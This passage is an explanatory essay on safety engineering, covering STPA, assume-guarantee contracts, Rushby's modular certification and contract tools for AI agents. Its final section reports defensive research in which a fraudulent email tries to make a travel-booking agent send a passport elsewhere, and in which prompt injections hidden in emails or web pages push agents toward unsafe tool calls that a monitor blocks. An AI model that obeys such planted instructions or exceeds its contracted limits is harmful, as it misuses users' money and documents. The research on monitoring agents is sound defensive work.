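Analysts can find only the hazards that their control structure reveals. Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, point out that drawing this structure relies on the "art of modeling", so the result may not match the real design. Fleming knows the method well, having published work on STPA with Leveson.

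In the small plant, for instance, one analyst might draw the controller, the valve, the pump and the operator, while another might also include the manager who buys the pumps. Only the second diagram allows for the unsafe control action "the manager orders a bigger pump without telling the engineers", so the two analysts could follow the remaining steps perfectly and still reach different conclusions.

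Sulaman and colleagues, citing earlier work on risk analysis, think two analysts who start from the same information will very likely get different results. Neither they nor Sun and Fleming measure how much STPA users' results differ. To find out, researchers could give the same design to several trained teams and compare their results.

### Why nobody can show that an analysis is complete

The table for the train door covers all eight contexts, but those contexts include only the variables that someone chose. Many trains have doors on both sides. Suppose a train is stopped and aligned with a platform on its left, and the command opens the doors on the right. Passengers could fall onto the track, but the table marks "open" as not hazardous in this context because none of its variables records which side the platform is on.

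An analyst could add that variable, which would double the number of contexts to 16. Ten yes-or-no variables would make 1,024. But no calculation can reveal a variable that nobody has thought of, so Thomas's method guarantees that its list includes every unsafe combination only for the hazards, controllers, commands and variables that the engineers supply.

Yes-or-no variables also leave out timing. Thomas adds columns for commands that come too early or too late, but these columns do not specify how late is too late. In Sun and Fleming's proposed extension, STPA+, designers work out the periods when an action must start and when it must not. For example, a car joining a busy road must start to merge before its lane ends, but only when there is a safe gap. In dense traffic, there might be no safe gap before the lane ends, so the driver has no safe moment to merge.

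Loss scenarios are even more open-ended. Thomas criticizes fault trees because nobody can check that they include every cause. One real fault tree for an aircraft collision warning system left out the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice the warning. An STPA user would have a good chance of catching this, since the method directs attention to feedback. But the same criticism applies to STPA, and the Google slides describe their prompts for finding scenarios as "not a checklist". The handbook's claim that the analysis "includes all potential causal factors in losses" is too strong.

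A partial answer, which Sulaman and colleagues take from earlier work by Fleming and co-authors, is that STPA analysts can stop looking for causes once they have an effective remedy. If the train also measures its speed by radar and the controller compares the two readings, analysts do not need to list every reason why a wheel might spin. This works only for unsafe control actions they have already identified.

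### When the document becomes the goal

Leveson warns that in safety work generally, a company may treat a finished analysis as proof that its system is safe. When engineers check for safety only after most of the design is finished, changes are expensive and everyone is under pressure not to find serious problems. She cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2006. The official review concluded that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for dangerous features.

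STPA makes this mistake easier to avoid, because engineers can start the analysis before they settle the design. But they can also do it late, to satisfy a customer or a regulator, and a long list of unsafe control actions looks thorough whether or not anyone acts on it. A reviewer would learn more by asking what the engineers changed in the design because of the analysis.

Even a good analysis can go out of date, as the one for pacemakers did. If the railway later buys carriages without connecting doors, a fire on a moving train could trap everyone inside, and the door controller would still satisfy every constraint on the list.

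## Deriving system safety from component contracts

STPA gives engineers a list of constraints, but they still have to show that the components together will satisfy them. This is hard because the same parts can make a safe plant or an unsafe one, as they did at the two filling sites. Computer scientists approach the problem formally by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each component, which states what it needs from its surroundings and what it does. Engineers can then try to derive the safety of the whole system from the contracts and the way the components connect.

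K. Mani Chandy, Jayadev Misra and Cliff Jones introduced this kind of reasoning in the early 1980s. Manufacturers later found a commercial use for it. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) describes how car and aircraft makers had begun to buy whole subsystems from suppliers. The makers then found errors late, when they put the subsystems together, and fixing them caused delays and extra cost. A contract settles in advance which company is responsible for what.

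### What a contract is

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of runs, where a run is again one complete history of the system. The assumption A contains the runs in which the component's surroundings behave as it needs them to. The guarantee G contains the runs in which the component does its job. The component itself is also a set, M, which contains every run it allows. It implements the contract if

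M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, whenever the component is working and the assumption holds, the guarantee holds too.

The contract for the small plant's two-second valve might assume a flow of at most 20 litres a second and guarantee that at most 40 litres pass after the command to close. With the bigger pump, 60 litres can pass. The valve still implements its contract, because the flow exceeds the assumed limit, so the mistake was connecting it to that pump.

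Before combining contracts, engineers replace G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all runs outside A. The valve's guarantee becomes "at most 40 litres pass, or the flow exceeded 20 litres a second". Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin call this step saturation in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*. It doesn't change which valves implement the contract, because the contract never required anything of a valve when the flow was too high. But an engineer who combined the bare guarantees would assume the 40-litre limit held even with the bigger pump.

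A contract (A′, G′) refines another contract (A, G) if, after saturation,

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G.

The refined contract has a weaker assumption, which more surroundings satisfy, and a guarantee at least as strong. For example, a valve that closes in one second could assume a flow of up to 40 litres a second and still let through at most 40 litres as it closes. An engineer can fit it anywhere the old valve was acceptable.

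### Combining contracts

Two saturated contracts combine into one contract for the pair of components, with

guarantee: G₁ ∩ G₂

assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption is that the environment satisfies both components' assumptions, except where the components already satisfy them for each other. A run outside G₁ ∩ G₂ cannot happen while both components meet their guarantees, so the environment does not have to prevent it.

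Suppose the old pump's contract assumes the right voltage and guarantees a flow of at most 20 litres a second. The valve's contract assumes that same limit, so when the two are combined, the right voltage is enough to ensure that at most 40 litres pass. The new pump guarantees only a flow below 30 litres a second. The combined contract must therefore still assume a flow of at most 20, and nothing outside the pump can ensure that. An engineer who repeated the calculation before ordering the new pump would find the problem.

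To show that a whole plant is safe, engineers write a top-level contract for it and check whether the combined component contracts refine that contract. If they do, and every component implements its own contract, the plant implements the top-level one. This relies on a result Benveniste and colleagues proved, that components which each implement their own contract jointly implement the combined contract. Kastenbaum and colleagues later checked the theory with Coq, a program that verifies proofs, and also proved that the combination formula gives the most precise contract possible, so it loses no information about the components.

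The calculation is consistent with the earlier finding that component specifications alone aren't enough to determine whether a plant is safe, because it also uses the piping diagram. Two contracts affect each other only through the quantities they share, such as the flow from a particular pump into a particular valve, and the diagram shows which quantities those are. The same contracts share different quantities at the north and south sites, so they combine differently.

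Contracts can also cover broken parts. In an example from Benveniste and colleagues, a monitoring unit shuts a system down if the control unit develops a fault. One contract describes normal operation and assumes the control unit works, and another describes the shutdown and assumes the monitor works. Together they assume only that the two units do not fail at the same time. As with a fault tree, an engineer still has to ask whether one cause could disable both.

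### When components rely on each other

In a feedback loop, each side depends on the other. Suppose a reactor's thermometer is accurate only below 150°C, and the computer keeps the reactor below 150°C only if the thermometer is accurate. Each component guarantees what the other assumes, but this alone doesn't prove that the reactor stays cool and the readings stay accurate.

Plain logic does not support this. Write P for "the reactor always stays below 150°C" and Q for "the readings are always accurate". The two contracts establish

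Q ⇒ P and P ⇒ Q,

which shows only that both are true or both are false. A run in which the reactor overheats and the thermometer misreads it is consistent with both contracts. The combination formula gives the same result, since the combined assumption works out as "P or Q". Somebody outside the loop would have to ensure one of the two, and nobody can.

The remedy is to reason one step of time at a time. Engineers strengthen the contracts to:

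- If the readings have been accurate up to step t − 1, the reactor is below 150°C at step t.
- If the reactor has been below 150°C up to step t − 1, the reading is accurate at step t.

Nothing comes before step 0, so both guarantees must hold at the start. Suppose one of them fails later, and consider the first step at which this happens. Both guarantees held at every earlier step, so by the two contracts they also hold at this one. This is a contradiction, so neither guarantee ever fails. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, describe the stronger contract as a guarantee that must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

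The argument needs a first bad step, and only violations of formal safety properties are sure to have one. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with two tiny programs. One keeps copying the number d into c, the other keeps copying c into d, and both numbers start at 0. Each program guarantees that its number is always 0 if the other's is, and both numbers do stay at 0. Each also guarantees that its number eventually becomes 1 if the other's does, but neither ever becomes 1. There is no first bad step here, because no single step violates "eventually becomes 1". Similarly, the steelworks signal stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

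Engineers cannot simply forbid circular arguments, because real systems contain circular dependencies. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives the example of networked computers that must know which machines are still in the group to synchronize their clocks, but need synchronized clocks to know who is in the group. The loop disappears once time is taken into account, because the clocks in one round depend on the membership list from the round before, which depends on the clocks from the round before that. Rushby verified the rule for this step-by-step reasoning with a proof checker. The proof was surprisingly short, although other groups had reportedly spent months on similar attempts without success.

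Some "eventually" properties can be proved in the same way. In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, McMillan wanted to prove that every instruction eventually finishes in a processor where one instruction may have to wait for another's result. An instruction always enters the processor at least one step after the instruction it waits for, so the proof can take instructions in order of arrival, assuming for each one that all earlier instructions finish. The two copying programs have no such order, and their "eventually" property cannot be proved because it is false.

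A reactor's temperature changes continuously, so there is no natural "next step" for a proof to use. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) therefore advances the proof in short intervals of fixed length. The fixed length matters because, if each interval could be half as long as the one before, the proof might take infinitely many steps and never get past the first minute.

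A design can be safe even when the attempt to prove it safe fails. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, showed that several valid circular rules are too weak to prove some true properties, and proposed a rule without this limitation.

### The batch reactor as a set of contracts

The English reactor that overheated during an alarm is a good test case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reaction gives off 40 kilowatts (kW) of heat once the catalyst is in. The condenser can remove 10 kW at low water flow and 50 kW at full flow. The top-level contract assumes normal water pressure and the usual ingredients, and guarantees that the condenser can always remove heat at least as fast as the reaction produces it.

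The components' contracts are:

- **Reactor:** Assuming the usual ingredients and at most one dose of catalyst, it produces no heat before the catalyst arrives and at most 40 kW afterwards.
- **Condenser:** Assuming normal water pressure, it can remove at least 10 kW at low flow and at least 50 kW at full flow.
- **Computer:** It raises the water flow after adding the catalyst, but if an alarm sounds, it leaves every control as it is.

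The refinement check looks for a situation that the component contracts allow and the top-level contract forbids. It covers only four combinations of catalyst and flow. The last two columns compare the original rule with a new one, which requires full flow before any catalyst enters and for as long as any catalyst remains, even during an alarm.

| Catalyst in reactor? | Water flow | Heat (kW) | Cooling (kW) | Safe? | Allowed by "freeze on alarm"? | Allowed by "full cooling first"? |
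|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Full | 0 | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Low | 40 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Full | 40 | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The original rule fails because of the third row, where the reaction produces 30 kW more than the condenser can remove. The new rule passes, with 10 kW to spare.

Writing out the contracts also shows that the reactor's 40 kW limit assumes at most one dose of catalyst. If an alarm freezes the controls while the catalyst valve is open, catalyst keeps pouring in and the limit no longer applies. So the computer must also guarantee to close that valve after one dose, whether or not there is an alarm.

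The top-level guarantee may be too strict, since it also forbids the plant's normal procedure of adding the catalyst and then raising the flow. Suppose the liquid can safely absorb 9,000 kilojoules of surplus heat, which takes five minutes to build up at 30 kW. If the flow normally reaches its full rate within two minutes, at most 3,600 kilojoules build up, and the normal procedure passes the check. Freezing the controls still fails, because nothing limits how long the operators may take to deal with the alarm.

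Engineers can also work backwards from the top-level contract and the contracts of the reactor and condenser to find the weakest contract that the computer must meet. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) automated this calculation for contracts that include "always" and "infinitely often". Earlier tools could check whether such contracts fit together, but could not calculate a missing one. To ensure that its answer is always sound, the new method may give a stricter contract than necessary.

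One of their examples, a car's emergency braking system, shows that an assumption about the future can easily be too weak. To keep moving, the car needs the road to be clear again and again. An earlier study had assumed that urgent danger would keep clearing and that lesser warnings would too. Both assumptions could hold while danger and warnings alternated forever, leaving the car at a standstill. Narter and colleagues therefore assumed that there would be infinitely many moments when both were absent.

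### From STPA to the top-level contract

A refinement check only compares contracts with each other. Sun and Fleming quote Leveson's objection that formal verification "can only show consistency between two formal models". If the reactor's top-level contract had only required some water to flow, the original design could have passed the check. The top-level contract therefore has to come from an analysis of what could hurt people, such as STPA.

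The top-level guarantee is that the hazard never occurs. For the reactor, this means the reaction never produces more heat than the condenser can remove. Ruling out an unsafe control action, as with the train doors, gives part of a controller's guarantee. The reactor's computer, for example, must never hold the water at low flow while catalyst is in the reactor.

Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate unsafe control actions into logical formulas automatically. When giving a command is unsafe in some context, the formula is

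always (context ⇒ the controller does not send the command).

For the train doors, the context is "the train is moving" and the command is "open". Withholding a command is harder to translate. A requirement that the doors open when the train is stopped and there is an emergency could mean that the controller must send "open" at every moment of the emergency, or at least once before it ends. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second meaning and add a separate formula for commands that come too late. Without that formula, a controller could wait until 20 minutes into a fire to open the doors and still satisfy the requirement, as long as the fire had not ended.

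Mistakes in these formulas are easy to miss. Petzold and von Hanxleden found that an earlier published formula for "too late" rejected a controller that sent its command immediately. The formula can be true only if the context never arises, so no controller could satisfy it during an emergency.

The translation fills in the guarantees but not the assumptions. Sun and Fleming recommend writing every constraint together with the assumptions that make it valid, and justifying any constraint written without them. In their example, an electric air taxi descends to a landing pad at a steady angle. It can hold that angle only if it has enough battery charge and the crosswind is not too strong. The landing site also limits the angle to keep aircraft away from the neighbouring pad, but this limit applies only in normal operation, because the taxi may need a steeper descent in an emergency. The payload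 and the height of the ground matter too. The final range of angles must respect all these limits, and it is valid only while all the assumptions hold.

Schaber, Mashkoor and Leuschel, in *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety using STPA and Promise Theory*, follow one such chain through a train control system. The loss is death or injury on a train, and one hazard is that trains come too close together. A trackside computer therefore must not give a train permission to enter a stretch of track that another train may occupy. It can meet this requirement only if every train reports its position regularly and with known accuracy, which requires a radio connection and working equipment on board. Schaber and colleagues write each link as a conditional promise from one controller to another, much like a contract. They ask experts to rate how dependable each promise is, and no promise can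 be rated higher than the conditions it depends on.

### Contracts for systems with learned components

A component trained on data, such as a program that estimates distance from camera images, rarely has a specification that anyone can prove. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts backed by different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove a contract, test it in simulation or assume it. The tool uses software described in *Pacti* (2023) for much of the contract algebra and records the evidence behind each conclusion.

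The main case study is a simplified emergency braking system that must keep a car more than five metres from the car in front. The car has three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned program. The braking system uses the median reading. The radar's maker is supposed to guarantee accuracy to within 10 centimetres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's maker guarantees the same in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee.

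When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it always lies within the range of the other two sensors' readings, which are both accurate. Both guarantees apply in 35 percent of the simulated cases, so Vin and colleagues could prove that the system perceives distance accurately in those cases and spend all their testing time on the other 65 percent.

After eight hours of simulation, they could conclude that the perception system met its contract in at least 95.59 percent of cases. They assumed that the brakes met theirs in at least 99 percent. At most 4.41 percent of cases can then go wrong because of perception and at most 1 percent because of the brakes, which gives a lower bound for the whole car of

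0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459.

The confidence in this bound is 99.8 percent, meaning the procedure would produce a correct bound at least 998 times in 1,000. Without the sensor guarantees, the same amount of testing gave only 91.55 percent. The contracts gave a better result in 15 minutes than the comparison method did in eight hours. The detailed results show that the comparison method also used separate contracts for the controller and the brakes, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the whole system as one block. It lacked the sensor guarantees, so the gain comes from using those.

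Adding the chances of failure does not require failures to be independent, as multiplying them did in the fault tree for the small plant. The sum gives a valid bound even if the same rainstorm affects the sensors and the brakes. But the bound gets weaker with every component. If a hundred components each meet their contracts 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them do is only guaranteed to be at least 90 percent.

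A simulation counted against the perception system if the distance reading was ever wrong by more than 10 centimetres. Many such errors would do no harm, so a bound of 94.59 percent doesn't mean that one trip in 18 ends too close to the car in front. However, the contract covers only cars travelling at up to 5.4 metres a second, about 19 kilometres an hour. The simulated camera's reading was the true distance with a little random noise added, so the study shows how to include a learned component in the argument but has not yet tested a real one.

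In the other case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. After eight hours the bound was 99.81 percent with contracts and 99.61 percent without, both at 99.9 percent confidence. The drone never broke its contract in either set of simulations. If all n runs succeed, the lower bound at confidence c is

(1 − c)^(1/n).

Testing alone gave 1,752 successful runs, for which the formula gives 99.61 percent. With contracts, Vin and colleagues simulated 1,738 difficult cases and counted another 1,980 as successes without simulating them, because they had proved that the drone would succeed in those cases if the sensors and controls performed as assumed. That made 3,718 successes, for which the formula gives 99.81 percent. The improvement comes entirely from the proof and its assumptions, not from any difference in how the drone flew.

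Contracts also save work when a component changes. If a company retrains its camera program, it has to repeat the tests that involve the camera, but the proof about the controller remains valid. Writing the proofs used to be the slow part. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking system's proofs by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement to be proved directly from the contract and uses a separate program to check the proof, so engineers do not have to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

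## What component contracts leave out

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers. eCFR's *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* calls these "products" and any smaller part an "article". A company can get approval to design and make an article, but this is not approval to install it in an aircraft, according to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* page. Examining every aircraft as a whole seems wasteful if engineers can verify components and combine their contracts.

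Rushby writes in *Scientific Certification* that the things people care about are properties of systems. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) expands on this. Engineers can predict a system's behaviour from its components quite well most of the time, which is good enough for a laptop that occasionally locks up. But safety has to hold all the time, and when it doesn't, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody expected.

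*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) uses the example of Concorde, which had crashed near Paris the year before. A Concorde tyre normally affects the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight along the runway and giving off heat after the wheels retract. A contract for the tyre would cover load, speed and grip on a wet runway. But a disintegrating tyre can break open the fuel tanks in the wing, which a tyre doesn't normally interact with. This hazard might not exist on another aircraft, so engineers have to examine the tyre as part of the aircraft that will use it.

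Rushby concludes that certifying components separately is infeasible in its most general form. He pursues a narrower goal, in which engineers certify each program for a particular aircraft using only assumptions about the other programs on board.

### Unknown pathways

Rushby distinguishes interactions along an unknown pathway, like the one from the tyre to the tank, from unexpected behaviour on a known pathway, like the false sensor readings that reached MCAS on the 737 MAX.

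In software, engineers can close off most unknown pathways. On older airliners, the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. On newer aircraft, many functions share processors and networks, which costs less and lets them work together more closely. With this sharing, a faulty program could overwrite another program's memory, use up all the processor's time or flood the network with messages.

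Partitioning prevents this. The operating system confines each program to its own memory and its own share of processor time, and additional hardware restricts when each computer may transmit. The programs cannot provide this protection themselves, because a failed program may not respect its limits.

Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities* requires that any effect on a working component be one that faulty components could have caused through their specified interfaces. Contract algebra depends on this because it treats components as affecting each other only through the quantities they share. Partitioning makes that true for software, but not for physical parts such as tyres.

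Partitioning alone can only establish that information does not flow where it shouldn't. For example, engineers can use it to ensure that secret data reach an unclassified network only through a program that removes the sensitive parts, but they need other evidence that the program removes the right parts. Rushby adds that most kinds of safety emerge from the interactions of many components, so engineers also have to check the pathways they left open.

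### Known pathways

One remedy is a monitor, a very simple component that checks for violations of a safety property and shuts down the component responsible. That component then does nothing instead of behaving wrongly, which a system with several layers of backup often handles well.

Shutting down a component after an error works only if the rest of the system can cope with the shutdown, and Ariane 5's main computer could not. Rushby attributes the loss of the rocket to two assumptions that nobody had properly recorded. One concerned the rocket's maximum horizontal speed, and the other was that an inertial unit would fail only through a random hardware fault.

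The other remedy is to verify the interactions with contracts. But companies often develop general-purpose components without knowing what the components will connect to, so one component's assumptions would match another's guarantees only by luck. Rushby therefore suggests calculating the weakest environment in which a component still does its job. A buyer can then check whether the new system provides at least that environment.

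### Coupling through the aircraft

Two programs can also affect each other without exchanging any data. A thrust reverser redirects the engine's thrust forward. The reverser and the engine may have separate controllers on separate computers, but the aircraft is still in danger if the reverser doors move while the engine is producing more than idle thrust. Partitioning cannot prevent this, because the controllers interact through the physical machinery, which control engineers call the plant.

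Rushby thinks engineers must analyse the whole aircraft here, using methods such as HAZOP. They then turn the results into requirements on each controller, such as "never move the doors above idle thrust".

Contracts can represent physical coupling, as those for the English reactor did by treating heat as a shared quantity. But somebody has to notice the coupling first, and no list of software inputs and outputs reveals it. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, similarly warn that engineers who study the contracts for a car's speed control and stability control separately could overlook how the two interact on a slippery road.

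### Components that have failed

Verification shows that things work correctly. As Rushby points out, certification must also show that they cannot go badly wrong when other things are already going wrong. A contract for the thrust reverser therefore has to cover what happens when the engine controller fails.

His solution is to give each component one normal contract and one or more abnormal ones, with weaker assumptions and weaker guarantees. For the engine and the reverser, two levels might look like this:

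| Level | Engine controller guarantees | Reverser controller guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | The engine is under control, and thrust readings are fresh | The doors open after landing, once thrust is at idle |
| 1 (abnormal) | The engine is under control, but there are no fresh readings | The doors stay locked shut |

Engineers then have three things to prove, under every combination of faults they have planned for:

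- Safe function means that the component does its own job safely. For example, the reverser doors never open in flight.
- True guarantees means that the component always delivers at least one of the guarantees in its contracts. For example, the engine controller never labels an old reading as fresh.
- Controlled failure means that a fault in one component does not lead to a worse fault in another.

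Controlled failure prevents a domino effect. Write fₐ for the severity of component A's own faults and gₐ for the level of guarantee it delivers, where higher numbers are worse. For two components, the requirement is

gₐ ≤ max(fₐ, g_b) and g_b ≤ max(f_b, gₐ).

This has the same circularity as the thermometer and the computer that relied on each other. If neither component has a fault, both could still be at level 5, because 5 ≤ max(0, 5). Reasoning one step at a time solves the problem here too. If each component's level depends on the other's level one step earlier, and both start at 0, neither can get worse than max(fₐ, f_b). A level 1 fault in the engine controller can then push the reverser to level 1, but the reverser's reduced service cannot push the engine controller to level 2.

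An attempt to make communication more reliable can let one component's failure stop another. Suppose the engine controller waits for the reverser controller to acknowledge each reading. If the reverser controller stops working, the engine controller could wait forever. Rushby advises that no component should let another control its progress. The engine controller should send its readings without waiting, and the reverser controller should check how old they are.

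Rushby thinks this approach might also give precise meanings to Perrow's two features of accident-prone systems. Tight coupling might correspond to difficulty in proving controlled failure, and interactive complexity to having too many complicated assumptions.

### The self-checking pair

Engineers often protect against random hardware faults with a self-checking pair. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, which do the same calculation. A checker compares the results, passes one on if they agree, and raises a fault flag if they differ.

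Rushby wanted to know exactly when this works. He used a model checker, a program that searches a design for runs that violate a stated property. The property was that whenever the flag is down, the output is what a faultless processor would have computed from the true input. Each time the search found a violation, he added an assumption that ruled it out and ran the search again.

The small plant can illustrate what he found. Suppose a self-checking pair controls the valve and must close it when the liquid reaches 100 centimetres. The true level is 103, so the correct output is "close". In each of these situations, both processors output "leave open" and the checker sees no disagreement:

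| Distributor sends | Processors | Why both output "leave open" |
|---|---|---|
| 103 to both | Both faulty | They make the same mistake |
| 90 to one, 95 to the other | Both working | "Leave open" is correct for 90 and for 95 |
| 103 to one, 90 to the other | The one that receives 103 is faulty | One makes a mistake that matches the other's correct answer for 90 |
| 90 to both | Both working | "Leave open" is correct for 90 |

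Rushby's four assumptions are that none of these things happens. With all four in place, the model checker verified the property.

The distributor may be just a soldered joint between two wires, but a bad joint can weaken the voltage so that one processor reads a 1 and the other reads a 0. The cases with a faulty processor require two faults at once, which Rushby considers improbable.

The case with 90 and 95 needs only one fault, and a common shortcut would hide it. Engineers often simplify a model by replacing the real calculation with something like x + 1, which never gives the same answer for two different inputs. Rushby left the calculation unspecified, so the search could consider functions that give the same answer for both. Engineers can fix this case by having each processor send its input to the checker along with its output. The checker then compares the inputs, 90 and 95, and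 raises the flag. Whoever uses the pair must still handle the case where 90 is sent to both processors.

Each row of the table describes a way for the design to go wrong, and denying it gives an assumption. In the notation of contracts, the weakest assumption under which a component M meets its guarantee G is

A = ¬(M ∩ ¬G).

The set M ∩ ¬G contains every run in which the component breaks its guarantee. An engineer who has found all those runs has also found the assumption, and vice versa. This is why Rushby calls assumption discovery the dual of hazard analysis.

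However, the search covers only what the model contains. Rushby assumed a perfect checker for simplicity and defined the correct output as whatever a faultless processor would compute. If the 100-centimetre mark is too high for a new pump, the faultless processor also closes the valve too late, and the model checker reports no error.

### Contracts for reused components

Graydon and Bate studied what happens when developers reuse a component in a system that the component's makers did not know about. Their example is software that estimates how much fuel a heavy road vehicle has left. A driver who trusts a wrong reading may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are very hard to control without engine power. The software can therefore contribute to an accident, even though it seems harmless because it has neither mass nor energy.

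One component converts a sensor reading into a percentage. Its contract guarantees

output = max(0, min(100, ⌊100 × (reading − empty) ÷ (full − empty)⌋)),

where "empty" and "full" are the readings for an empty and a full tank, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose an empty tank reads 200, a full tank reads 800, and a short circuit produces a reading of 1,000. The calculation gives 133 percent, which the formula caps at 100, so the gauge shows a full tank. The component has met its contract exactly. Graydon and Bate warn that safety analysts could miss such a hazard if they misread the contract and thought the component produced no output after a hardware error.

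Contracts for general-purpose components have been described as guesses about what future systems will need. For example, a component might briefly suspend all interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle something urgent. This is too ordinary to mention in one system but dangerous in another. Developers also cannot show that a list of assumptions is complete, because people cannot reliably name everything their software relies on and a formal model may oversimplify the world. Engineers therefore still need to analyse the hazards of each new system, even when every stated assumption is met.

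Much of the evidence doesn't transfer either. Developers who compile a program for a different processor have to repeat the tests, because the compiler may introduce errors. A promise that a task takes at most a millisecond might hold only with one compiler, at one clock speed and without interruptions. Graydon and Bate would mark such a figure "informative only". Some evidence does transfer, such as a review showing that the test plan covers the requirements.

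It is also hard to state how much confidence to place in a contract. Many industries grade components by safety integrity level, but standards define the levels differently, and Graydon and Bate know of no evidence that combining two components of one level achieves the next higher level. For very reliable software, estimated failure rates generally come from expert opinion, even though they look more exact than integrity levels.

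*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) proposed a partial remedy. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and Kelly divides it into modules in which engineers record claims, evidence and context. They can then check, for example, whether the arguments about the software and the vehicle assume the same kind of use. This check exposes contradictions only between assumptions that were recorded.

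### Contracts for AI agents

Two projects from 2026 apply contracts to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and tools to carry them out, such as software for sending email or making payments. Unrecorded assumptions are an especially serious problem for agents because their environment includes websites, companies and people.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to prove that each action is acceptable before taking it. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros including fees, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300-euro fee for the agency. The agent must send a proof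 with every request, and the Airlock carries out the request only if the proof is valid. If a fraudulent email persuades the agent to try to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock does not release the passport.

The Airlock works with records, and the family cares about what happens in the world. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that obeying the contract keeps the world safe, even with a malicious agent, if the checking software works correctly and four further conditions hold:

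- Coverage: the descriptions of the tools include every change to the records that could happen while a tool is running.
- Fidelity: the records remain a true description of the world.
- Adequacy: whenever the records satisfy the contract and describe the world truly, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified.
- Isolation: the agent can act only through the Airlock.

For the travel budget, the argument is

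actual charges ≤ recorded commitments ≤ 2,000 euros.

The Airlock enforces the second inequality. The first depends on fidelity, which depends on the payment company. If the records show 1,900 euros spent but the company adds an unrecorded 150-euro fee, the family has spent 2,050 euros even though the agent obeyed every clause. Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If a booking is cancelled, a record that the hotel issued a confirmation is still true, but a record that the hotel is holding the room becomes false.

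Like partitioning, isolation lets engineers study the tools and services once instead of studying every agent that might use them. They still need to check that the tools are compatible. For example, making a booking might change something that is fixed according to the payment tool's description.

Ciliberto and colleagues then ask who is responsible for each condition. The parties can prove it, assign it to someone, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or accept the risk openly. A programmer might prove that the software records every payment before sending it, while the hotel takes responsibility for holding the room. The parties might accept the risk that their definition of safety omits something. For example, a contract could require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agreement that protects both parties may still harm other people.

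The proofs, which Ciliberto and colleagues checked by computer, cover one agent under one contract. The group has not yet measured how much work it takes to write such contracts, or how often an agent can find the proofs it needs in time.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a simpler tool called ContrAgent, which is closer to Rushby's monitors. It checks each proposed tool call against contracts about the whole sequence of calls so far, and the agent doesn't have to supply a proof. For example, one contract forbids refunds before an approval and limits them to $42, so ContrAgent blocks a proposed $50 refund even after the agent gets approval.

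ContrAgent separates what the agent controls, such as its calls and the amounts in them, from what the environment controls, such as tool results and permissions. A report can therefore show whether the agent broke its guarantee or the environment broke an assumption. For example, if the service that supplies refund limits sends invalid information, the environment is at fault. ContrAgent can also withhold the invalid information from the agent, whereas in an ordinary contract a broken assumption only releases the component from its guarantee.

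Xiao and colleagues tested the tool on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. Company rules permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

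The result is strong, but the researchers built the contracts from the same written rules that the test used to decide which tasks were forbidden. The test therefore shows that ContrAgent enforces known rules well, but not whether those rules are adequate. The agent in this test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and stronger models may need less enforcement. Xiao and colleagues' sample of recorded runs of the same tasks contained 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 by GPT-5. Two of the three ContrAgent researchers also work for the company whose software ContrAgent was developed from.

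Another test used recorded attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. ContrAgent would have cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. In 82 percent of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others changed what it wrote to the user. ContrAgent can detect only what tool calls reveal, and it relies on the surrounding software to report them accurately.

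### People as part of the environment

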